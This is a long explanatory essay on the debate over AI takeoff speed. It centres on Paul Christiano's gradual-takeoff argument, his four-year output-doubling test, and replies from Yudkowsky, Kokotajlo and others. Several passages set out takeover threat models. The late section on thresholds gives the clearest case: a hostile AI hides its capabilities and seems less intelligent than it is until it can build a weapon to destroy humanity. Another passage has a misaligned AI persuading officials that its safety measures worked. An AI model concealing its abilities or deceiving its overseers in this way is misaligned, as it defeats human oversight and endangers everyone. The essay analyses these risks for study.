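# Objections to fast AI takeoff: Paul Christiano's arguments and what they do to the risk

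## The dispute over how abruptly AI will become powerful

A *takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from limited influence to powers far beyond those of humans. Not everyone expects one, and those who do have disagreed for almost two decades about how abrupt it will be. Some expect a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from a small role in the economy to overwhelming power too suddenly for anyone to respond. Others think that weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive. The best-known case for this gradual view comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

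*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Many authors treat the takeoff as the period between the two, but Christiano's objection is largely about what happens before AGI.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's timescales

The idea that machines might pass from one level to the other quickly goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence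 far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning.

Gizmodo, which reprints Good's famous passage, calls it a "simple and elegant proof". It is a good argument for a feedback loop in which each machine helps to build the next, but Good did not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. His wording fits an explosion that takes thirty years as well as one that takes a weekend. He also began with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, which leaves out what weaker machines would have been doing before it.

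Today, *intelligence explosion* usually means AI progress that accelerates because AI contributes to AI research. The mechanism is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put durations on the process in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises it, he started the clock at human-level machine intelligence and sorted takeoffs by how long they last from there:

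- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days.

To judge how fast a takeoff was likely to be, Bostrom wrote the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He expected the effort to grow, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and then because the AI would start doing the work itself. At the *crossover point*, AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do, and after that each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. He thought recalcitrance might also fall, since a new system could read the whole internet or run on far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow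 one.

The guide's author reconstructed the argument for a fast takeoff in ten steps, then admitted not believing it. One good reason for doubt, given in a comment below the guide, is that a project reaching human level will probably have used the internet and cheap hardware to get there, so these are unlikely to be still unused at that point. The classification of takeoff speeds has lasted better than this argument, though its boundaries vary between authors. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a fast takeoff could take months and a slow one only years. Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, with a test based on how soon output doubles. A takeoff that is slow in his sense could last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

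### The classic fast-takeoff scenario

In outline, the scenario that first worried people begins with a single project, perhaps a small one, building a system that is good at AI research. The system improves its own design, each new version is better at making further improvements, and within days or weeks it is far more capable than any other system. Rival projects that were a few months behind can no longer catch up. The project, or the AI itself if its makers have lost control of it, then has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others.

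This story combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. The LessWrong entry *AI takeoff* describes a hard takeoff (an older name for much the same thing) as an increase in capability that is fast, abrupt and local, meaning that it happens inside one project. But the whole AI industry could speed up together, with no firm far ahead. Progress could also be very fast and still pass through every intermediate level, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, another essay from the same community, distinguishes from a true jump. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't refute the others, and overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

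*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 retelling of the dispute, explains how the speed of takeoff affects what people should work on. Before a fast takeoff, conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away. Researchers would have to work out in advance how to make a superintelligence safe, with no chance to learn by trial and error on systems nearly as strong. But whoever built the first one would have complete control over the process and could get it right without lobbying anybody. In a gradual takeoff, people would see transformative AI coming and could test systems slightly below human level, but the outcome would depend on competing companies and governments, with nobody able to steer it. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should invest in shaping government and corporate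 policy, and the less in getting every technical detail right ahead of time.

### From 2008 to 2021

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the first long public argument about how abruptly AI will become powerful in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky was a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI later republished the exchange as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is the participants' word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

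Yudkowsky held that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would soon carry it to superintelligence. By Alexander's account, he thought this could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each advance building on earlier ones. He also asked what made AI special, since people have long used tools to make better tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to build a toolset that would rapidly improve itself, and Hanson asked why Good's argument should not apply to that as well.

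Hanson also believed that the first human-level AIs would be uploads, meaning human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was. That seems right about Hanson's forecast, but the Engelbart question does not depend on uploads, and anyone who expects AI's feedback loop to be exceptional still needs to answer it.

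Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started from Good's paper and recast the question as one about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Hanson, in a review of Bostrom's book, again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

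The case for gradual takeoff took its modern form over two days in February 2018. On the 23rd, the research group AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a catalogue of reasons to expect a sudden jump in progress around AGI. The group found none of them compelling but still considered the question open. On the 24th, Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly weaker version of any powerful AI will come first and will have nearly as large an effect. Katja Grace, who introduced the AI Impacts catalogue in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), wrote that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time". She had started the catalogue because years of argument had changed so few minds. She added that many people who had thought hard about the subject did expect a sudden local takeoff, so she was probably missing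 something. Christiano made a similar admission about his own list of arguments.

Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, in a series of chatroom conversations that MIRI hosted and published almost unedited. On September 14 he went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage, then debated it live with Christiano. They resumed on September 20 with Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and in October and November they discussed near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence. In its index to the conversations, MIRI summarizes Christiano as thinking that the technology for AGI essentially exists already, in systems such as the language model GPT-3, and needs only steady scaling over the coming decades. It summarizes Yudkowsky as thinking that nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that the discovery will probably come as a surprise and lead very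 quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world.

That is a fair description of the two positions in 2021, but it ties Christiano's case too closely to language models. His main argument does not depend on them, and he wrote the essay two years before GPT-3 existed. The conversations settled little. The participants often talked past each other and struggled to find predictions on which they clearly differed.

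### What Christiano disputes

Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, although people often conclude that he doubts it when they hear that he argues for a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as writing that powerful AI will help to develop better AI and that "this will lead to runaway growth". He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will start early and build.

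Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mostly about what the world will be like when the first superintelligence arrives. Christiano expects AI to have already transformed the world by then, with economic growth far above anything in living memory and governments having had some time to notice. In a fast takeoff, as he understands it, the world just beforehand would look much like the world of 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this description in 2021, when he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone died very suddenly.

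One LessWrong author complained, in a post called *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, that readers predictably take "slow" to mean that AGI is a long way off. Christiano meant nearly the opposite, because if weaker systems matter as much as he thinks, AI will have a larger effect on the world sooner. He also still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which surprised Alexander when the two talked.

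Alexander says that Christiano took over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, and both men deny that a single project is likely to leap ahead of everyone else. Their forecasts otherwise differ greatly. Hanson expects many contributors and slow accumulation, and he sees no strong reason to think AI that improves AI will behave differently from other self-reinforcing technologies. Christiano expects runaway feedback, possibly within a few years of the first great upheaval, so his view gives much less reason to relax about the pace of events than Hanson's does.

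Other critics reject the intelligence explosion itself, or at least the speeds that Bostrom considered. A writer at Econlib sides with Hanson if superintelligence comes at all, but is surprised that Hanson finds it plausible, arguing that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" that AI research could go from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. This is a reasonable objection to the fastest scenarios, but it has little force against an explosion that takes three or four years, and Christiano could accept most of it without changing his forecast.

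If the Econlib writer is right to doubt superintelligence, the danger from it goes away too. The effect of Christiano's argument on the danger is harder to work out, because a gradual takeoff still ends with machines far more capable than people. Grace thought a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without any sudden step in progress, although she considered this less likely. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how likely a fast takeoff is, and how much of the danger from advanced AI depends on one.

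## What counts as a fast takeoff

People who call a takeoff fast may mean that AI progress jumps above its past trend, that the takeoff is short in calendar time, or that economic growth rises steeply. The classic scenario has all three, so in the early debate it rarely mattered which one a speaker meant. The distinction matters for Christiano's argument because he defined takeoff speed by economic growth, while many of his critics were thinking about the other two.

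### Jumps, short durations and growth

A *discontinuity* is a jump in some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If a new program improves on the old record by as much as the whole field did in the previous ten years, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The measure has to be specified because the same event can be a jump on one measure but not on another. In the September 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which contained very little new AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance. AlphaGo was a jump without the other two features, since it had no visible effect on economic growth and AI did not become overwhelmingly powerful in the following months.

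A takeoff can be short without a sudden jump in capability. Suppose one AI system is just good enough to transform the economy, and the same method with three times the *compute* (the processing power used to train and run AI) produces a superintelligence. A company scaling up at its usual pace might go from the first to the second in a year. Every system it trained would fit the existing trend, but the economy would have almost no time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

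Growth can also shoot up without a jump in the technology. If two rival powers kept their AI secret for twenty years while it improved along its old trend, and then agreed to sell it to everyone, world output would rise very steeply, even though the AI had taken decades to develop.

### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth because he thinks it is a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including military ones. He predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He counts a takeoff as fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on, with the same four-to-one ratio.

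Growth of 3 per cent a year, roughly what the world economy manages now, doubles output in about 23 years. The growth rates for shorter doubling times are much higher:

| Output doubles in | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 16 years | 4.4% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If the world economy doubled in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1, the takeoff would count as slow, because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. Christiano pictures a fast takeoff as growth going from 3 per cent a year to 3000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between. At 3000 per cent, output grows 31-fold in a year and doubles about every ten weeks. This path counts as fast because output would have grown by less than 13 per cent in the four years before the jump, well short of doubling.

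The word "complete" is essential because, if the two intervals could overlap, almost any growth explosion would count as slow. For example, if output grew by 3 per cent a year for three years and then doubled in the fourth, it would more than double over the four years, even though nothing unusual happened in the first three. The four-year interval therefore has to end before the one-year interval starts.

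The sequence of halving doubling times is a case of *hyperbolic growth*. In exponential growth the growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the level of output, Y:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

The growth rate is then a × Y^b. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If b is 1, doubling times halve, as in the path above. The five doublings in that path take 31 years, all later doublings together would take one more, and the formula gives infinite output in year 32. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the model can describe only a stretch of history. On such a curve, the doubling that ends when the first one-year doubling begins takes 2^b years, so the curve passes Christiano's test if b is at most 2.

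Forecasters have fitted curves of this kind to the long-run record of world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, notes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that in David Roodman's model, the median date at which world output reaches infinity is 2047. He also mentions the usual reply, that growth has been stagnating for about a century and the hyperbolic phase is over. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay that applies such a model to AI itself, gives a reason AI might restart hyperbolic growth. A billion dollars cannot make the mathematician Terence Tao's brain run twice as fast, but spending it on compute would greatly speed up any current deep learning system.

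A calculation Christiano made in a later online discussion implies that smooth growth in AI can still fail the test. Suppose total output is human output plus AI output, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that, AI output was 1/81, so the total had gone from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. But if AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output has hardly grown before then. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, so a failed test does not show that AI made a sudden leap. Christiano listed reasons to expect more gradual growth in practice, chiefly that people and machines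 produce more together than separately.

### Have economies ever accelerated this sharply?

Christiano once said the threshold was roughly set to break any plausible historical precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that there were two precedents, citing AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The page, whose corresponding author was Kokotajlo, uses estimates of world output from Wikipedia. For each date, AI Impacts checked how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

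World output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. Records from before then are sparse, but at the growth rate just beforehand, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far more than the rule's limit of 24,000. The doubling in the three centuries after AD 1300 would be a third case of fast takeoff if output had not already doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before it fell back.

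Christiano conceded that he had been wrong, although he was somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would soften the two accelerations. His doubt is reasonable because, according to the commenter, the series combines many papers' estimates of human population with an assumption that output per person hardly changed early on. It may therefore reflect archaeologists' population estimates more than actual output. But the concession removes one reason for treating a fast takeoff as very unlikely. If the estimates are even roughly right, the economy has at least once sped up by more than a factor of four between one doubling and the next. That happened over millennia, however, so it is a precedent only for the shape of the growth curve.

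### Where output misleads

Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which growth stays near 5 per cent until everyone suddenly dies, is hard to classify with any test based on output. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output on trend, but an AGI that builds its own nanotechnology could leave the trend because neither would restrain it. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky was willing to count machines consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling of world output. No four-year doubling would come before it, so the takeoff would be fast. But if output means goods and services for people, it drops to zero and no one-year doubling ever happens, so the test can't be applied.

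Yudkowsky also described a world that passes the test for a slow takeoff and ends just as badly. Language models persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles in four years. Somebody then builds an AGI that kills everyone. The growth came from better immigration and housing policy and did nothing to make the AGI safer. Christiano could accept this, because he has said he is predicting that AI performance will grow continuously, not that the risk will emerge gradually.

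Kokotajlo's objection is more general. He thinks the date that matters is the *point of no return*, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, even if it isn't visible yet. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and any acceleration in growth. But the two may need different AI abilities, and each would follow the abilities it needs after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

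He lists several ways for the point of no return to come first:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, while automating the economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers.
- Conquest can be quicker than building factories and chip plants. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
- A misaligned AI may only need to persuade those in power that its safety measures worked, when many respected people already say so.
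- Great powers may hoard their best AI, or AI propaganda may damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer deal with the problem.

Kokotajlo does not claim these arguments are conclusive, and he accepts that growth might accelerate years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expects AI products to have such short development cycles that companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. So they disagree partly about how quickly businesses can put AI to use.

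Kokotajlo's historical example was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already too late for other societies to stop them. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the first rate, sustained over the 6,000 years to AD 1000, would have multiplied the world's population by about 4,000, while the usual estimates are nearer 50. Growth in the leading countries had therefore sped up well before 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought. It still counts against using world output as the measure, because an acceleration in one country can matter a great deal before it shows up in the global total.

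He proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring. Before the first possible point of no return, there would be smaller failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, many competing projects, and a world that new technology had already made strange. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. Two of his scenarios show how far this definition can differ from Christiano's test. In one, weaker AI is hugely profitable and everyone is alarmed, but products take years to spread, and economic growth rises from 3 per cent to 300 per cent only after the point of no return. That takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive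 to transform the economy quickly. A four-year doubling of the economy therefore still comes before a one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

These examples show that output is a poor stand-in for safety. But Kokotajlo's definition has a problem besides the vagueness he admits. It makes it true by definition that gradual progress leads to warnings and widespread concern, which is one of the main points in dispute. Christiano's test leaves that question open to evidence.

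Another objection is that vastly different technologies can have almost the same effect on measured output, because economists measure output using a basket of goods. Suppose the basket costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper while the other half stays the same. The basket now costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys almost twice as much. Statisticians can update the basket as spending changes, but they would then have to decide how to value goods that nobody could buy before. Christiano has since said that a takeoff could be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how one values AI's research work.

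Output also misses AI that is powerful in the laboratory but barely used outside it. A company could have a system that matches its best researchers while hospitals and building sites carry on as before. Tom Davidson's takeoff model avoids this problem by measuring what AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

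Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields. On the fast view, centuries of progress take months or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical work behind its own production, such as making hardware, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Her measure avoids the basket of goods, but it would also lag, because on the fast view AI becomes vastly superhuman through software alone, during months when physical technology hardly improves.

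### Warning, correction and dominance

Whether people get a warning depends mostly on whether progress jumps. Forecasters can estimate roughly when AI will become dangerous by extending the trend, but not if the decisive step is a leap. Governments would find a sharp rise in economic growth much harder to ignore than a researcher's graph, but if Kokotajlo is right, that rise may come too late to help. Very gradual progress also carries a risk, since people may get used to each change and never decide it is time to act.

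The *time to correct mistakes* is calendar time, measured in months and years. Engineers need time to find out why a system misbehaved and train a better one, and legislators need even longer. Smooth progress helps because slightly weaker AI can assist with the repairs, but a smooth takeoff that lasts three weeks leaves little time for them. A sudden jump followed by ten years of stagnation would be much easier to recover from, provided the jump itself was not fatal.

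*Dominance by one actor* depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast technology is advancing. If physical technology advances ten years in each calendar year, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress. At five hundred years per calendar year, it amounts to 250 years, and Planned Obsolescence concludes that a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably be decisive. A jump inside one project could create such a lead at once, while a jump from a published method might leave the leading companies level. World output combines everyone's production, so it cannot show which of these has happened.

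## Christiano's main argument: a slightly weaker system comes first

Christiano's prediction about doubling times follows from a short argument in *Takeoff speeds*, which he posted on his blog, The Sideways View. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world radically, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would bring.
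3. Incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Alexander puts the idea in everyday terms in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If someone can build a cool thing now, someone could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier, and that version would still have been pretty cool.

Christiano spends most of the essay answering, one at a time, the reasons other people had given for expecting a jump. He wrote it partly hoping that somebody would state the case for a fast takeoff in a way that made sense to him, because its supporters seemed to have wildly different reasons.

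The three steps don't specify how long before the better AI the slightly worse one arrives. If it came only a week earlier, it would have no time to transform anything, and Christiano's test requires a gap of at least four years. He therefore has to rely on his supporting arguments, about what developers aim for, what happens in crowded fields and when investors put their money in, to show that the gap would be long enough.

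### Developers optimise for usefulness

Anyone designing an AI system has to trade some qualities against others. For example, a more general system may cost more to run, and a faster one may make more mistakes. The *Pareto frontier*, a term from economics, is the set of best available designs, those that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. One reader summarised Christiano's position as saying that this frontier will probably advance slowly, and Christiano confirmed that this was accurate.

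Suppose the first AI able to handle any office task costs $1,000 an hour and takes a day to answer a question. Most businesses would not want it, but a drug company might. If generality is as valuable as believers in fast takeoff think, developers will build this slow, expensive version as soon as they can and sell it to whoever will pay. As the price falls to $100 an hour and then to $10, more customers will buy it. General AI will then become cheap and quick enough to replace most workers only after a long period of gradual improvement, because developers accepted high prices and slow answers to get generality early.

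Christiano accepts that qualities nobody is aiming for change rapidly all the time. Alexander gives the example of a company that designs better and better products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices and creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can only happen at a company that has ignored an obvious way to make money for years, and Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to be so careless. He explains the sudden success of humans compared with chimpanzees in a similar way, since evolution was not selecting for engineering ability.

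Christiano does think one kind of neglect would make a hard takeoff very likely. This would happen if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for generality should make AI's path at least somewhat different from evolution's. But he called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance, because we can know that the path will be different without knowing what it will look like. In particular, the difference doesn't show that AI will pass through a stage where it is almost as deep as a human mind, covers most of the same subjects and has a tenth of the impact. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he had tried to work out how much ability each improvement adds, and he wanted that kind of argument here too. He has a point, because the gains could still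 be large even if developers who want usefulness take each one as soon as they find it.

### Crowded fields use up the easy gains

Christiano expects small gains because many people will be looking for them. A newcomer with money can make a large leap on a problem that only a few people have worked on, because they will have missed easy improvements. Once thousands of well-paid people are working on it, they have already found most of those improvements.

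Machine learning projects often fail until someone adds a missing trick, such as batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside a neural network so that it trains more reliably), and then suddenly work. Christiano expects this to keep happening to individual projects but not to the world's best systems, because their makers already know the tricks. He thought AlphaGo made its leap because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and he estimated that even this leap amounted to only a few years of progress.

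In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $100 billion a year on computer hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. He expected spending to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, so anyone trying to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had already tried most things. As a rough rule, he considered it surprising for a research programme to produce something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return is not surprising if someone picked the case because it went well. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if annual research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

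A commenter on the debate proposed that the jumpiness of a field's progress depends on the total effort going into it and on how *lumpy* its discoveries are, meaning how much of the progress comes in a few large pieces. More effort makes progress smoother at any level of lumpiness, but if the discoveries are lumpy enough, some jumps would remain even with tens of trillions of dollars of spending. The commenter still leaned towards expecting smooth progress, because real projects involve so many fiddly details that one brilliant idea rarely decides the outcome.

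Someone else replied that smooth progress may cause crowding, rather than the reverse. People crowd into fields that offer many small, profitable improvements and avoid fields where progress depends on rare breakthroughs. This weakens Christiano's argument less than it might seem to, because a crowded AI field is evidence of small steps in either case. But it is evidence only about the kinds of AI that people are already building.

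One reader of *Takeoff speeds* described how AI could improve suddenly even with many groups working on it. Some computing methods require work that grows far faster than the size of the problem. Sorting a million items by comparing each with every other takes about a trillion steps, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. Perhaps the last obstacle to self-improving AI is a problem that everyone currently solves by such a slow method. One discovery could then remove it, and the computers needed might already exist.

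Christiano asked for a past example of such a jump with significant economic effects, and said even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The reader could offer only an unpublished and rather academic result, and guessed that most problems have had zero, one or two jumps this large in all of history. This supports Christiano's view of what usually happens, but a single jump would be enough for a fast takeoff if it came at a critical step.

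### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano uses an argument about investment to answer the worry that an AI could go from harmless to overwhelming in one expensive training run. Suppose a project can raise X dollars to train an AGI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise X/2 and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world". That investor would then have made "absurd profits" for six months. By the same reasoning, a rival could have spent less money sooner, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the later project's assets.

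Some invented figures show why the offer looks so good. If X is $10 billion, the earlier project costs $5 billion. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so if the earlier AI raises it by 1 per cent for six months, the gain is $500 billion. A company that keeps a tenth of that receives $50 billion. Even investors who gave the project only a one-in-five chance of success would expect to get back twice what they put in.

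The same reasoning applies again, because someone could have spent $2.5 billion six months before that. But each step adds only six months, so the four-year test would take at least eight steps. Eight halvings bring the cost down to X/256, or about $39 million, and an AI trained for that sum would already have to be starting to transform the economy. Christiano offered the halving as an illustration, not a law, so the $39 million should not be read as his estimate. Still, the number of times the argument can be repeated depends on how quickly usefulness falls as spending falls. If usefulness drops sharply after one step, the world gets six months of warning.

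Yudkowsky objected that the argument assumes most of what Christiano is trying to prove. If there is no runaway self-improvement and no threshold of understanding, then half as much training may well produce something like half as much ability. But anyone who expects such thresholds has no reason to accept that half the training produces a slightly weaker version of the same system.

He also thought Christiano assumed that companies can control whatever they can build. He thought an AI able to transform the world quickly, despite resistance from every bureaucracy, would be strong enough to improve itself without limit if its makers let it run for longer. Careful makers would hold it back until they could use it to prevent a catastrophe, and careless ones would lose control of it, so neither group would collect six months of enormous profits. He could imagine a company selling a superhuman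 translator for six months before the world ended, but he thought this would neither double world output nor save anybody.

His point about control is good for AI just short of superintelligence. It is weaker for systems well below that level, which companies could sell without much danger and could still change the economy a great deal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much more advanced the decisive system would be than products on the market. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky agreed that AGI would come from a project that was trying to build it, but he expected it to be a research prototype much more advanced than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes a long time.

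### Yudkowsky on ideas, thresholds and hindsight

Yudkowsky called the premise about impact "a massively invalid reasoning step". He thinks a small difference in the technical ideas behind an AI can lead to a large one in its abilities, and a small difference in abilities to a large one in its effects on the world. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system may have much less than 95 per cent of its ability. He asked where he could find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Bitcoin also had no predecessor, launched a year earlier, with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

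Christiano answered that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology they would contain. He argued that if some AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and that earlier AI would have done it first. Yudkowsky's examples do refute the inference from shared ideas to shared impact, but this version of the argument no longer depends on it.

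Amazon and Bitcoin show that one project can far outgrow its near-copies, which matters for whether a single actor could dominate, but they are weaker as evidence about speed. Amazon took more than two decades to reach its present size, and Bitcoin took about twelve years from its launch to reach a total value of $1 trillion, so the rest of the world had years to notice both. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even next to the AI industry of 2021. Another participant pointed out that anyone who uses startups as evidence has to count the failures too. If startups as a whole returned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy returned 5, that would count against the crowded-field model, but a return of 10 per cent would be the ordinary reward for taking risks.

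Yudkowsky's examples of thresholds are harder to answer. About an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago had the first nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could, and it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. Yudkowsky thinks AI will meet similar thresholds in its surroundings. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, but an AI that might be only slightly more capable would act if it was sure of hiding everything.

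*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a numerical example. Suppose a hostile AI has an IQ of 200, its IQ doubles every six months, and it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to wait a year while seeming less intelligent than it is. During that year, the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow, and then the catastrophe would come without warning.

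Christiano accepts that thresholds exist, but he wants a specific reason to expect one. He said people can give "fantastic arguments" for why nuclear weapons would break the pattern of gradual progress, and he doesn't think anyone has given comparable ones for AI. The threshold for concealment seems to matter more for safety than for his forecast. A treacherous AI can still do valuable work while it waits to act. To keep the economy on its old course, it would have to hide most of its usefulness from companies training it to be useful, and the AIs of rival companies would have to do the same. But people could easily live through the whole economic transformation Christiano predicts without learning that their AI systems were hostile.

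Yudkowsky also objected that the premise about a slightly worse AI may be true only in hindsight. Whatever happens, he said, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed towards the final one. But the earlier system may not have been the one whose results persuaded a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up, in which case the premise would be true but wouldn't have helped anyone predict what happened.

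Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would count as an AI that makes people twice as good at AI research, and whether it would be enough if an old algorithm laid out a new chip and researchers using the chip then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said that it wouldn't, because the entire field would have to move twice as fast, even with all the practical delays. If human gatekeepers prevented that from ever happening, he would have been wrong. He also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would at first earn less than $10 million a year and then roughly double its income each year. He complained that Yudkowsky's view allowed almost anything to happen until just before the end.

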